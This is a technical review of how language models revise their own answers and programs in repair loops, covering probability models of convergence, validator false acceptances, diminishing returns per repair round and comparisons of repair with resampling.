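Models trained to reason before answering often check and revise along the way. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what such models do after their first candidate answer. The remaining reasoning used 17–48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, because it mostly confirmed the candidate. These figures leave out corrections made before the first candidate, so they understate what revision contributes. A separate request to revise may add nothing. In Zhang's test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K, such a request fixed 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong, although about half of the original reasoning had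 been cut short by a token limit.

Some models can notice more of their own errors than they do, but something has to trigger that ability. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how models handle an error in their own output with how they handle the identical error from an outside source. Most models corrected the outside error more often, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a "blind spot" of 41%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) recounts that the average for fourteen open models was 64.5%, and that adding the single word "Wait" reduced it by 89%. A loop might therefore do better if it presents the model's artifact as someone else's draft.

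Separating the reviewer from the author has worked on very hard problems. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad in which the model is prompted to check a proof step by step and report every problem without fixing any. Separate calls make the repairs. Using publicly available models, the system reached gold-medal level. It is unclear how much revision contributed to this result. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) cites a system called Nomos, which achieved top results in the 2025 Putnam mathematics competition by generating many solutions in parallel, scoring them and combining the best, with no repair from feedback.

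A second attempt can help even if the review contributes little. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection raised the pass rate of every model on an open-ended task, yet 85% of the attempts repeated the same kind of failure. Just telling the model to retry worked about as well as giving it keywords or instructions from its own reflection. Reasoning models did no better than others.

### What a user's feedback adds

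In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend measured how much outside information helps a model revise answers. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, and had another model plant an error in each, in four ways. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users lost its condition and would have deleted all users. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers, either alone or with a short comment from a simulated user.

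| What the model received | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A comment that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A comment on what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| A comment on how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The comments reveal, in turn, that there is an error, where it is and how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash needed little help with any of these steps, which would have been surprising in 2023. Qwen3-8B gained from each kind of comment, and most from being given the solution. For Qwen3-8B, the paper's running text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for the first and last rows. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample of 400 answers each.

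Every answer in the experiment contained an error, so it didn't measure how many correct answers an unprompted revision would have made wrong. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the users' complaints without seeing them and 89% after seeing them. Qwen3-8B resolved 26% and 53%. These figures are less reliable because a model did the scoring, and human annotators agreed with it much less often than on the planted errors.

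Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether a stronger model could replace the user. They selected 205 planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback, and showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both the corrected answer and the one that was still wrong. It preferred the corrected answer in 55% of cases. Errors from Qwen3-8B were easier for it to judge, and it chose correctly in 81% of those pairs. A second model used as a validator is therefore likely to miss many of the errors that the first model could not find alone.

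## Does the loop converge, and on what?

A loop with an outside validator usually converges on acceptance, because if every attempt has some chance of passing, one eventually will, though the accepted artifact may still be wrong. A model that keeps revising its answers without a validator also converges, but on a level of accuracy that may be lower than its initial one. Both results follow from simple probability models that assume the chances of success stay the same from round to round, which is often not true of real loops.

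### A formula for repeated revision

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how accuracy changes over repeated rounds of intrinsic self-correction. It uses two probabilities. The confidence level (CL) is the chance that a correct answer stays correct after one more round. The critique score (CS) is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct.

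An answer that is correct after a round was either correct before and survived, or wrong before and became correct. If Acc_t is the accuracy after round t, adding the two cases gives:

```
Acc_t = CL × Acc_(t−1) + CS × (1 − Acc_(t−1))
      = α × Acc_(t−1) + CS,    where α = CL − CS
```

Accuracy stops changing when a round breaks as many correct answers as it repairs wrong ones. Yang and colleagues call this level Upp. Setting both accuracies in the formula equal to Upp and solving gives:

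```
Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS)
```

Subtracting Upp from both sides of the first formula shows that each round multiplies the distance from the limit by α. After t rounds:

```
Acc_t = Upp − α^t × (Upp − Acc_0)
```

The distance shrinks towards zero if α lies between 0 and 1, and faster when α is small. The starting accuracy, Acc_0, does not affect the limit.

Suppose CL is 0.95 and CS is 0.3. Then α is 0.65 and accuracy converges to 0.3 / 0.35, or 85.7%. Revision therefore raises the accuracy of a model that starts at 60% and lowers the accuracy of one that starts at 90%.

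| Round | Accuracy from a start of 60% | Accuracy from a start of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The model that starts at 90% has more correct answers to lose, as in Tyen and colleagues' calculation. Out of 1,000 answers, one round makes 45 of the 900 correct ones wrong and corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones. "Upp", short for upper bound, limits accuracy from above only for a model that starts below it.

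Zhang counted how many answers real models repaired and broke in a single round. One result is close to the worked example. The last column gives the accuracy that models would eventually reach if their repair and break rates stayed constant, calculated from these counts with Yang and colleagues' formula.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Correct answers kept (CL) | Wrong answers corrected (CS) | After one round | Predicted limit |
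|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 94.6% | 35.0% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 98.6% | 20.7% | 87.6% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 80.9% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 64.6% |

On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama corrected a larger share of its errors than OLMo did, but its accuracy fell while OLMo's rose. OLMo's limit is higher because it changed so few correct answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, even the small Llama model's predicted limit is well below the 80.1% it reached without revision in Geng and colleagues' tests, so a better first prompt would help it more than any number of further revision rounds.

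### How well the formula fits

Yang and colleagues measured CL and CS in one round of revision, used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. The predictions closely matched the measurements across eight models and eight benchmarks, though they didn't test every combination. In another test, they replaced some of Llama 3 8B's first answers so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time. When they prompted the model with "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, accuracy fell towards a lower limit, as the formula allows.

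*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit and compares it with the accuracy that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached on five mathematics benchmarks. The predictions were off by 2.88 percentage points on average. Three were within 0.1 points, so the errors on the other two benchmarks must have averaged about 7 points.

The limit suggests revising an answer only when its chance of being correct is below the limit. This rule is harder to apply to single questions. Wang and colleagues tried to predict the chances of repair and damage for each question, but found the estimates too unstable and used one average per benchmark instead. Zhang trained a classifier to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B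 on a test of causal reasoning, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively produced no gain.

Yang and colleagues tested only intrinsic self-correction. They left loops with external feedback to future work, so the close fit is not evidence about loops that use compilers or schema checks. The derivation assumes that the model sees only its latest answer, whereas many repair loops keep the whole conversation in the prompt. It also treats CL and CS as constant over rounds, which the paper shows only for Llama 3 8B.

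### What a perfect validator changes

With a perfect validator, the loop never revises a correct artifact, so CL is 1 and the formula becomes:

```
Acc_t = 1 − (1 − CS)^t × (1 − Acc_0)
```

Accuracy now rises towards 100% whenever CS is above zero. With CS still at 0.3, accuracy that starts at 60% reaches 72% after one round, 86% after three and 93% after five. The limit in the earlier example was 85.7%, so protecting correct answers matters more in the long run than the model's skill at repair, which determines how long the loop takes.

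Yang and colleagues simulated this case by stopping as soon as an answer was correct, which is how Huang and colleagues used the answer key in 2023. The simulated curves again matched the formula. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also tested correction with and without an answer key. Their method has the model find its first wrong reasoning step, return to the step before it and continue from there. When an answer key determined which solutions needed correction, the method raised accuracy by 20–40% across eight open models. When the models had to decide for themselves, it still improved accuracy overall, but other self-correction methods could break more answers than they fixed.

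A proof checker can come close to this ideal, but a schema check falls far short of it. False rejections can bring CL back below 1. Yang and colleagues' formula cannot represent false acceptances, because in it every wrong answer gets another chance to be corrected.

### Long runs on very hard problems

A model may improve on a hard problem even if it rarely corrects a wrong answer, provided that it makes correct answers wrong even more rarely. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition. If a round corrects a wrong solution with probability p and makes a correct one wrong with probability q, the long-run chance of a correct solution is p / (p + q), which exceeds one half when p is greater than q. This is the same limit as Yang and colleagues', in different notation.

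The formula does not guarantee convergence to a correct solution, although the paper's abstract describes it that way. If p is 6% and q is 5%, the long-run chance of a correct solution is 55%, and each run keeps switching between right and wrong solutions. The chance approaches that limit slowly, with the gap halving about every six rounds. Liu and colleagues therefore run many copies in parallel and take a majority vote. Voting can succeed even when p is somewhat smaller than q, because the correct solutions all give the same answer while the wrong ones tend to differ.

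One experiment tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A majority vote over 128 separate attempts had failed on nine of them. A majority vote over 64 parallel runs, each with up to 80 rounds of checking and revising, was right on five of those nine. One of the five took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens. Across all 60 problems, the average accuracy of a single run rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 problems.

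These runs did not use the model's verdicts to decide when to stop. Liu and colleagues also tried the stopping rule from Huang and Yang's Olympiad system, which accepts a solution after five consecutive passes and gives up after ten consecutive failures. With that rule, the same model solved only two of the nine problems. Some runs gave up too early, and others accepted a wrong solution.

Their appendix explains how a loop can accept wrong solutions more often than it corrects them. Suppose the model passes a wrong solution 80% of the time when it checks its own work. The solution then has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of passing five checks in a row. If a revision has less than a 33% chance of correcting it, the loop is more likely to accept the solution than to correct it, so a process that starts from a wrong solution has at most an even chance of ending with a correct one.

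Majority voting suits competition problems because their answers are numbers. It is harder to use on programs or configuration files, since two correct ones are rarely identical.

### The 4/δ bound

Loops that write and verify software often have to pass several checks in order. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, model such a process as four stages:

1. The model generates the code or its formal specification.
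2. The code compiles.
3. The system finds loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass through a loop.
4. A solver proves that the program meets its specification.

At each stage, an attempt succeeds with probability δ and moves the process to the next stage. If the attempt fails, the process repeats the stage. The verified state after the fourth stage is absorbing, meaning that the process never leaves it.

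The number of attempts at one stage follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/δ, where δ is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Four stages therefore take 4/δ attempts on average, or 8 when δ is 0.5 and 13.3 when δ is 0.3. If δ is above zero, the process eventually reaches the verified state with probability 1.

In this model, 4/δ is the exact average number of attempts, although the title calls it a bound, and a single run can take longer. With δ at 0.5, the average is 8, but 36% of runs need more than that, and a budget that lets 95% of runs finish has to allow 13. One equation in the paper gives 4/δ − 3 instead, which can't be right for this chain because it implies that a model that never failed would pass four stages in one attempt. The paper's formula for the chance of a very long run gives values that are too low, because it multiplies the chance by 1 − δ for every attempt,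 as if only one stage were left. With δ at 0.5, it puts the chance of needing more than 17 attempts below 0.01%, but the correct figure is 0.6%.

Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials that match the prediction. In each trial, a program added four random numbers drawn from the geometric distribution, with no language model, compiler or solver involved. The match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that real loops behave this way. The paper leaves tests with real models to future work.

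The model depends on three assumptions that real loops can break.

The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same at every stage and on every attempt. Dantas and colleagues collect published success rates from 0.36 to 0.88, but these come from different systems doing different tasks. If two of four stages succeed on 90% of attempts and the other two on 30%, finishing all four takes 8.9 attempts on average. The formula gives only 6.7 when used with the mean success rate of 60%, because the harder stages take up most of the attempts.

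The guarantee assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that misunderstands a diagnostic may repeat the same failed repair. If the model has no chance of passing a stage, δ is zero there and the guarantee no longer applies.

**The 4/δ estimate assumes that the process never returns to an earlier stage.** But a change that satisfies the solver can stop the code from compiling. If δ is 0.5 and half of the failures in later stages send the process back to the start, the average rises from 8 attempts to about 16. The process still finishes eventually, but a budget based on 4/δ would be much too small.

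### Acceptance and correctness

Even if all these assumptions held, the model would show only that the loop ends in acceptance, not that the accepted program is correct.

A simple model separates the two kinds of convergence. Suppose each round produces a correct artifact that the validator accepts with probability c, and a wrong artifact that it accepts with probability w. Otherwise the validator rejects the artifact and the loop tries again. After n attempts:

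```
chance that the loop has accepted something = 1 − (1 − c − w)^n
correct share of accepted artifacts         = c / (c + w)
```

The probability that the loop accepts an artifact tends to 1 as n grows, but the share of accepted artifacts that are wrong doesn't depend on n. If c is 0.4 and w is 0.1, the loop eventually accepts an artifact for almost every task, but one in five of those artifacts is wrong.

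| Attempts | Tasks with an accepted artifact | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Correct share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 15.0% | 80% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 70.0% | 17.5% | 80% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 77.5% | 19.4% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80% |

These numbers are illustrative, and real values of c and w will vary between tasks and rounds, but the example shows why a high pass rate can mislead. A developer who looked only at the second column would see the pass rate rise from half the tasks to nearly all of them, and would miss that the number of wrong artifacts the loop outputs almost doubles over the same attempts.

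Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same result for resampling, with c = τp and w = f(1 − p). Here p is the probability that the model is right, τ is the probability that the validator accepts a correct artifact, and f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. For example, if the model is right half the time and the validator accepts 80% of correct artifacts and 20% of wrong ones, c is 0.4 and w is 0.1.

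Reducing the validator's acceptance of wrong artifacts from 20% to 5% raises the share of accepted artifacts that are correct from 80% to 94%. Improving the model's accuracy from 50% to 70% instead raises that share to 90%. If false rejections cut the validator's acceptance of correct artifacts from 80% to 40%, the share would fall to 67%, because wrong artifacts would get more chances to pass first.

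Experiments on code generation show the same limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval exercise. They used the benchmark's original tests as the validator and HumanEval+ to judge correctness. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. For several weaker models, so many of these were wrong that even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

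Mathematics has a similar problem. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) graded solutions both automatically and by hand. The gap between the two grades persisted as the number of samples grew, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

Using several validators helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to 500 competition mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote among more judges can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct, if the vote increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

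### Why later rounds succeed less often

Repair loops often fix a smaller share of the remaining failures in each round. This can happen even if the model and the tasks stay the same, because the easy cases are fixed first and the harder ones remain. The model may also be getting worse, perhaps because failed attempts are filling up its prompt, but a falling success rate isn't enough to show this.

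Suppose a loop starts with 2,000 rejected artifacts. Half are easy to repair, with an 80% chance of success in each round, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. For simplicity, assume the validator makes no mistakes.

| Repair round | Easy cases left | Hard cases left | Repaired in this round | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 45% |
| 2 | 200 | 900 | 250 | 23% |
| 3 | 40 | 810 | 113 | 13% |

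The first round repairs most of the easy cases, so more than four-fifths of the cases entering the second round are hard. The success rate continues to fall towards 10%, although no individual case has become harder to repair.

This selection effect makes forecasts from the first round too optimistic. If every failure had a 45% chance of being repaired in each round, three rounds would repair 83% of the failures, but in the example they repair 63%. Iyengar gives a measured case of the same error. Llama 3 8B solves a competition mathematics problem 27% of the time on average, so ten tries would solve 96% of the problems if they were all equally hard. The measured success rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

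The effect also weakens the assumption that CS is constant. In the example, each case keeps its own chance of repair, but the average over the remaining cases falls from 45% to 13%. Dantas and colleagues' choice of δ has a similar weakness, because most of the published rates they cite come from single or first attempts. A retry starts with cases that have already failed once, so it is probably less likely to succeed.

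To test whether the model is really getting worse, a developer could save some artifacts from the first round and have the model repair each one several times from the same starting point, which gives a success rate for each case. If later rounds do worse than these rates predict, something other than selection is also lowering the success rate, such as a misleading history in the prompt.

Selection can also make later acceptances less trustworthy. Suppose that the validator in the example also accepts 5% of wrong artifacts in each round, for both easy and hard cases. Then 90% of the artifacts accepted in the first round are correct, compared with 80% in the second and 71% in the third, because correct repairs become rarer while false acceptances continue at the same rate. Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern in their HumanEval tests, where the false-positive rate rose with the number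 of attempts. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves.

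## How many repair rounds pay off, and when is it better to start again?

On short programming exercises, the first two or three repair rounds usually bring most of the gain. If the program still fails, starting again from the original task often works at least as well as another repair, especially with a small model. In long agent runs, however, continuing has mostly worked better than restarting, which throws away thousands of tokens of work.

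### Gains by round

Kiecker and colleagues ran four existing repair tools and a plain chat loop on tasks that involved writing programs, writing tests or translating code, with up to ten repairs per task. They used three low-cost models, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and GPT-4o-mini. For five of the six set-ups, the table shows the increase in the share of completed tasks over the previous step, averaged over the three models. The last column is an estimate of the increase over all ten repairs, made by compounding these averages.

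| Loop and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Share of the total gain by repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 77% |
| INTERVENOR, writing programs | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 67% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 91% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 97% |
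| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96% |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three to four repairs bring most of the achievable gain. In all six set-ups, an estimated 81% or more of that gain was reached by the fourth repair. But OpenCodeInterpreter had little left to gain after one repair, while the plain chat loop was still improving by more than a tenth at the fourth.

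The 871% overstates the benefit of repair. Without the tests in the first prompt, very few first programs passed, probably because the short task descriptions leave out details such as the function's name. The first repair round then supplied information that the version with tests in the first prompt had from the start.

The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. With LDB, Qwen started near 30% and Gemma near 85%, but both curves flattened at about the same point. This conclusion comes from comparing the curves by eye. The researchers did not repeat every configuration, so some smaller differences may be noise. They also warn that stronger models may need fewer repairs.

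Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. Each model had a first attempt and up to four repair rounds, with the error message as the diagnostic. Five of the seven are shown here.

| Model | HumanEval: first attempt | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | MBPP: first attempt | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs |
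|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 89.1% | 92.2% |

Two rounds produced 76–95% of the total gain, depending on the model and benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained most on HumanEval, but its first score was low partly because its reasoning text interfered with code extraction. Some of its repairs therefore fixed a problem that better extraction would have prevented.

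Adding up Arimbur's HumanEval counts for all seven models gives the chance that another round would succeed:

| Repair round | Programs still failing | Repaired in this round | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

Part of this fall comes from the selection effect, since the easy cases leave the loop first. Repair rates by error type are consistent with this. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of name errors (references to something undefined), 66% of syntax errors and only 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but returns a wrong result. A name error identifies what is missing, whereas a failed assertion may reveal little about the faulty logic. On MBPP, whose exercises are shorter, models repaired about 63% of failed assertions.

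The decoding settings may also have made the later rounds less effective. Arimbur ran the models at temperature 0, so they always picked the most likely token, and each repair prompt contained only the task, the latest program and its error. If a model returned a program unchanged, the next prompt would be the same as the last one, and in principle the model would keep returning that program however many rounds remained.

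A better repair prompt can help as much as extra rounds. With two repairs, Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points when the prompt asked it to reason about the cause of the error before fixing it, and 6.7 points when the prompt contained only the error message and a request for a fix. Some of that difference may be noise, because the model's first-attempt score varied from 81.1% to 84.1% between runs with the same first prompt.

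### Harder tasks and newer models

HumanEval and MBPP are easy for current models. In a small test on 50 competition problems, Arimbur found gains of 2 to 16 points from repair, but none of the four models solved more than 16% of the problems.

Other systems also gain most from the early rounds on more specialised work. In *Rule-Guided and Trajectory-Aware Repair for LLM-Based HLS Generation* (2026), on turning ordinary-looking code into circuit designs, the first three rounds brought 70–83% of the gain on two benchmarks, and the fifth still added some. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a system that writes specifications and programs in the proof language Lean, with up to 18 repair rounds each time a problem enters the loop. The system recovered most first failures within two rounds. Repair helped most on the hard problems, where it raised the share accepted from 22.1% to 95.7%.

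Some tasks benefit from more than three repair rounds. *More with Less* (2026) tests three models on translating parallel programs between two programming frameworks, OpenMP and SYCL. At most 12.5% of the first translations worked, but the success rate kept rising over nine repairs, to between 58.3% and 79.2%. The comparison is with a single first draft, however, so it doesn't show how many tasks ten independent drafts would have solved.

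Extra rounds also help more when the diagnostic is informative. *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (2026) compares plain error messages with messages that include retrieved information about the software. After one round, 46.0% of 113 failed programs were repaired with the richer messages, against 38.1% with the plain ones. After five rounds, the gap had grown from 8 points to almost 19 (77.9% against 59.3%).

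Newer models differ in how much they gain from each repair round. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), where models repaired failed software builds, GPT-5 gained more in the third round than in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing after the first round because it usually edited the files once and then only rechecked them.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 fixed most of the recoverable problems in two passes. In later passes, up to the limit of five, they tended to edit the same places in similar ways. The paper attributes this to the models' own reasoning rather than to harder problems, but a falling success rate alone is consistent with either explanation. None of these studies tested a repair loop with a GPT-6 model, so the best number of rounds for the strongest models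 of late 2026 is still unknown.

### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, proposed a way to calculate when a loop should give up on a program and start again. They model the effectiveness of successive attempts as exponential decay:

```
E(t)      = E_0 × e^(−λt)
half-life = ln 2 / λ
attempts until effectiveness has fallen by θ% = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ
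```

E_0 is the share of tasks that the first program solves, t counts the debugging attempts after it, and λ is the decay rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, E_0 is 56.7% and λ is 1.114, so each attempt is about a third as effective as the one before. Effectiveness halves after 0.693 / 1.114, or 0.62, attempts and has fallen by 80% after 1.44. The index rounds these numbers up, so the restart points come after one and two debugging attempts.

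The curve fitted 13 of 18 models very well on HumanEval but fitted three poorly, including GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every task in about two attempts, which left too few points for a fit.

A good fit does not mean that a model is losing its ability to debug. E_0 measures how well the model writes programs for all the tasks, while later points measure how well it repairs programs that have already failed. A drop after E_0 is therefore expected, and the selection effect lowers the later points further. Adnan and Kuhn also left out attempts with no successes before fitting the curve.

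The fresh-start experiment is more useful for designing a loop. Each model had six attempts in total. At the calculated restart point, the loop cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original task. The numbers in brackets are the debugging attempts made before the restart.

| Model | No restart | Restart at the 50% threshold | Restart at the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5% | 72.0% (1) | 70.1% (2) |
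| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% (3) | 91.5% (5) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% (1) | 90.2% (2) |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% (2) | 95.1% (3) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3% | 86.6% (1) | 85.4% (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% (1) | 81.7% (2) |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% (2) | 57.3% (4) |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% (1) | 96.3% (3) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2% | 95.1% (2) | 94.5% (4) |

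The paper's text says that all six models evaluated improved, but its table lists nine. Two of them, Codestral and Devstral, each lost 0.6 points (one task out of 164) with a restart at the 50% threshold. All nine improved at the 80% threshold, though some by only about one task.

The experiment supports fresh starts more than it supports the formula. Adnan and Kuhn tested restarts only at the two calculated points and did not compare the results with six independent programs. For five of the nine models, the 50% threshold meant restarting after one debugging attempt, so a simple rule such as "repair once, then start again" might have done just as well.

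### Repair against resampling

A repair loop gives the model extra attempts as well as feedback. To measure what the feedback adds, a study has to compare repair with resampling, in which the model writes several independent programs using as much compute as the repair loop.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with sampling new ones at equal budgets, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. Repair often brought little or no advantage, and the result depended on the split between first drafts and repairs. On APPS, a set of programming problems that includes competition questions, repair with GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as resampling when the model wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but only 0.97 times as well when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each. Several different first drafts make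 it more likely that at least one is close to correct.

It is hard to predict whether repair or resampling will work better, because they tend to succeed on the same tasks. If a task is easy enough for the model to have a good chance of fixing its program, it also has a good chance of writing a correct one from scratch. Better feedback had a clearer benefit for repair. When human programmers explained the bugs, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 wrote the explanations itself.

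### Choosing a program to repair

A loop can choose between repair and resampling as it runs. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced REx, an algorithm that chooses before each model call whether to repair an existing program or write a new one. It favours programs that pass many tests, but becomes less likely to select a program each time a repair of it fails.

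For each program, REx keeps a probability distribution over the chance that the next repair will succeed:

```
Beta(1 + C × h,  1 + C × (1 − h) + N)

mean = (1 + C × h) / (2 + C + N)
```

Here h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed repairs so far, and C sets how much weight the test results carry. REx draws one random number from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, usually picks the most promising program but sometimes tries another. REx treats a fresh start as the repair of an empty program, with both C terms set to zero.

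With C set to 10, the estimates could look like this:

| Option | Tests passed | Failed repairs or fresh drafts | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair program A | 80% | 0 | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 |
| Repair program A later | 80% | 5 | Beta(9, 8) | 0.53 |
| Repair program B | 60% | 0 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 |
| Repair program C | 0% | 0 | Beta(1, 11) | 0.08 |
| Write a new program | – | 5 | Beta(1, 6) | 0.14 |

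REx would probably begin with program A. After five failed repairs, B looks slightly better. If C were the only existing program, a new draft would be the better choice even after five drafts had failed. (The paper's own formula for the mean has 2C in the denominator instead of C, which does not follow from the distribution.)

With GPT-4, REx needed about half as many calls as the best alternative on APPS competition problems, and between a fifth and a half as many on a software verification task. It saved no calls on introductory APPS problems, and the final number of solved problems was usually only modestly higher. REx also depends on a validator that gives partial credit, because if every failed artifact scores zero, the scores don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless draft. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) presents a successor, CodeTriage, that also uses the content of a proposed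 edit to choose what to pursue.

### Newer comparisons

Arimbur compared repair with five independent samples for four newer models on HumanEval.

| Model | Repair: tasks solved | Five samples: tasks solved | Repair: tokens | Five samples: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
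| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more competitive with resampling as models improve and always uses fewer tokens. The first conclusion is plausible, but the differences are small, and repair ran at temperature 0 while resampling ran at 0.8.

The token comparison is less convincing. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the resampling figures appear to include all five samples for every task. For Llama 3.3 70B, that means 820 calls for resampling and 236 for repair. A resampling loop with a validator could also stop at the first success, and at about 280 tokens per sample, it would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

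Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a better-controlled test with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Every method got up to eight retries at the same temperature and stopped at the first success. Verma also included a placebo prompt that showed the failed program with no feedback except that it was wrong. The results are for MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests.

| What the model received on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
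|---|---|---|---|
| The task only (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Also the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Also an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Resampling beat repair at the two smaller model sizes and roughly tied with it at 7 billion parameters. It also used the fewest tokens at every size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% of tasks on its first attempt and 12 percentage points more after repair. Without the resampling comparison, that whole gain would have looked like a benefit of repair.

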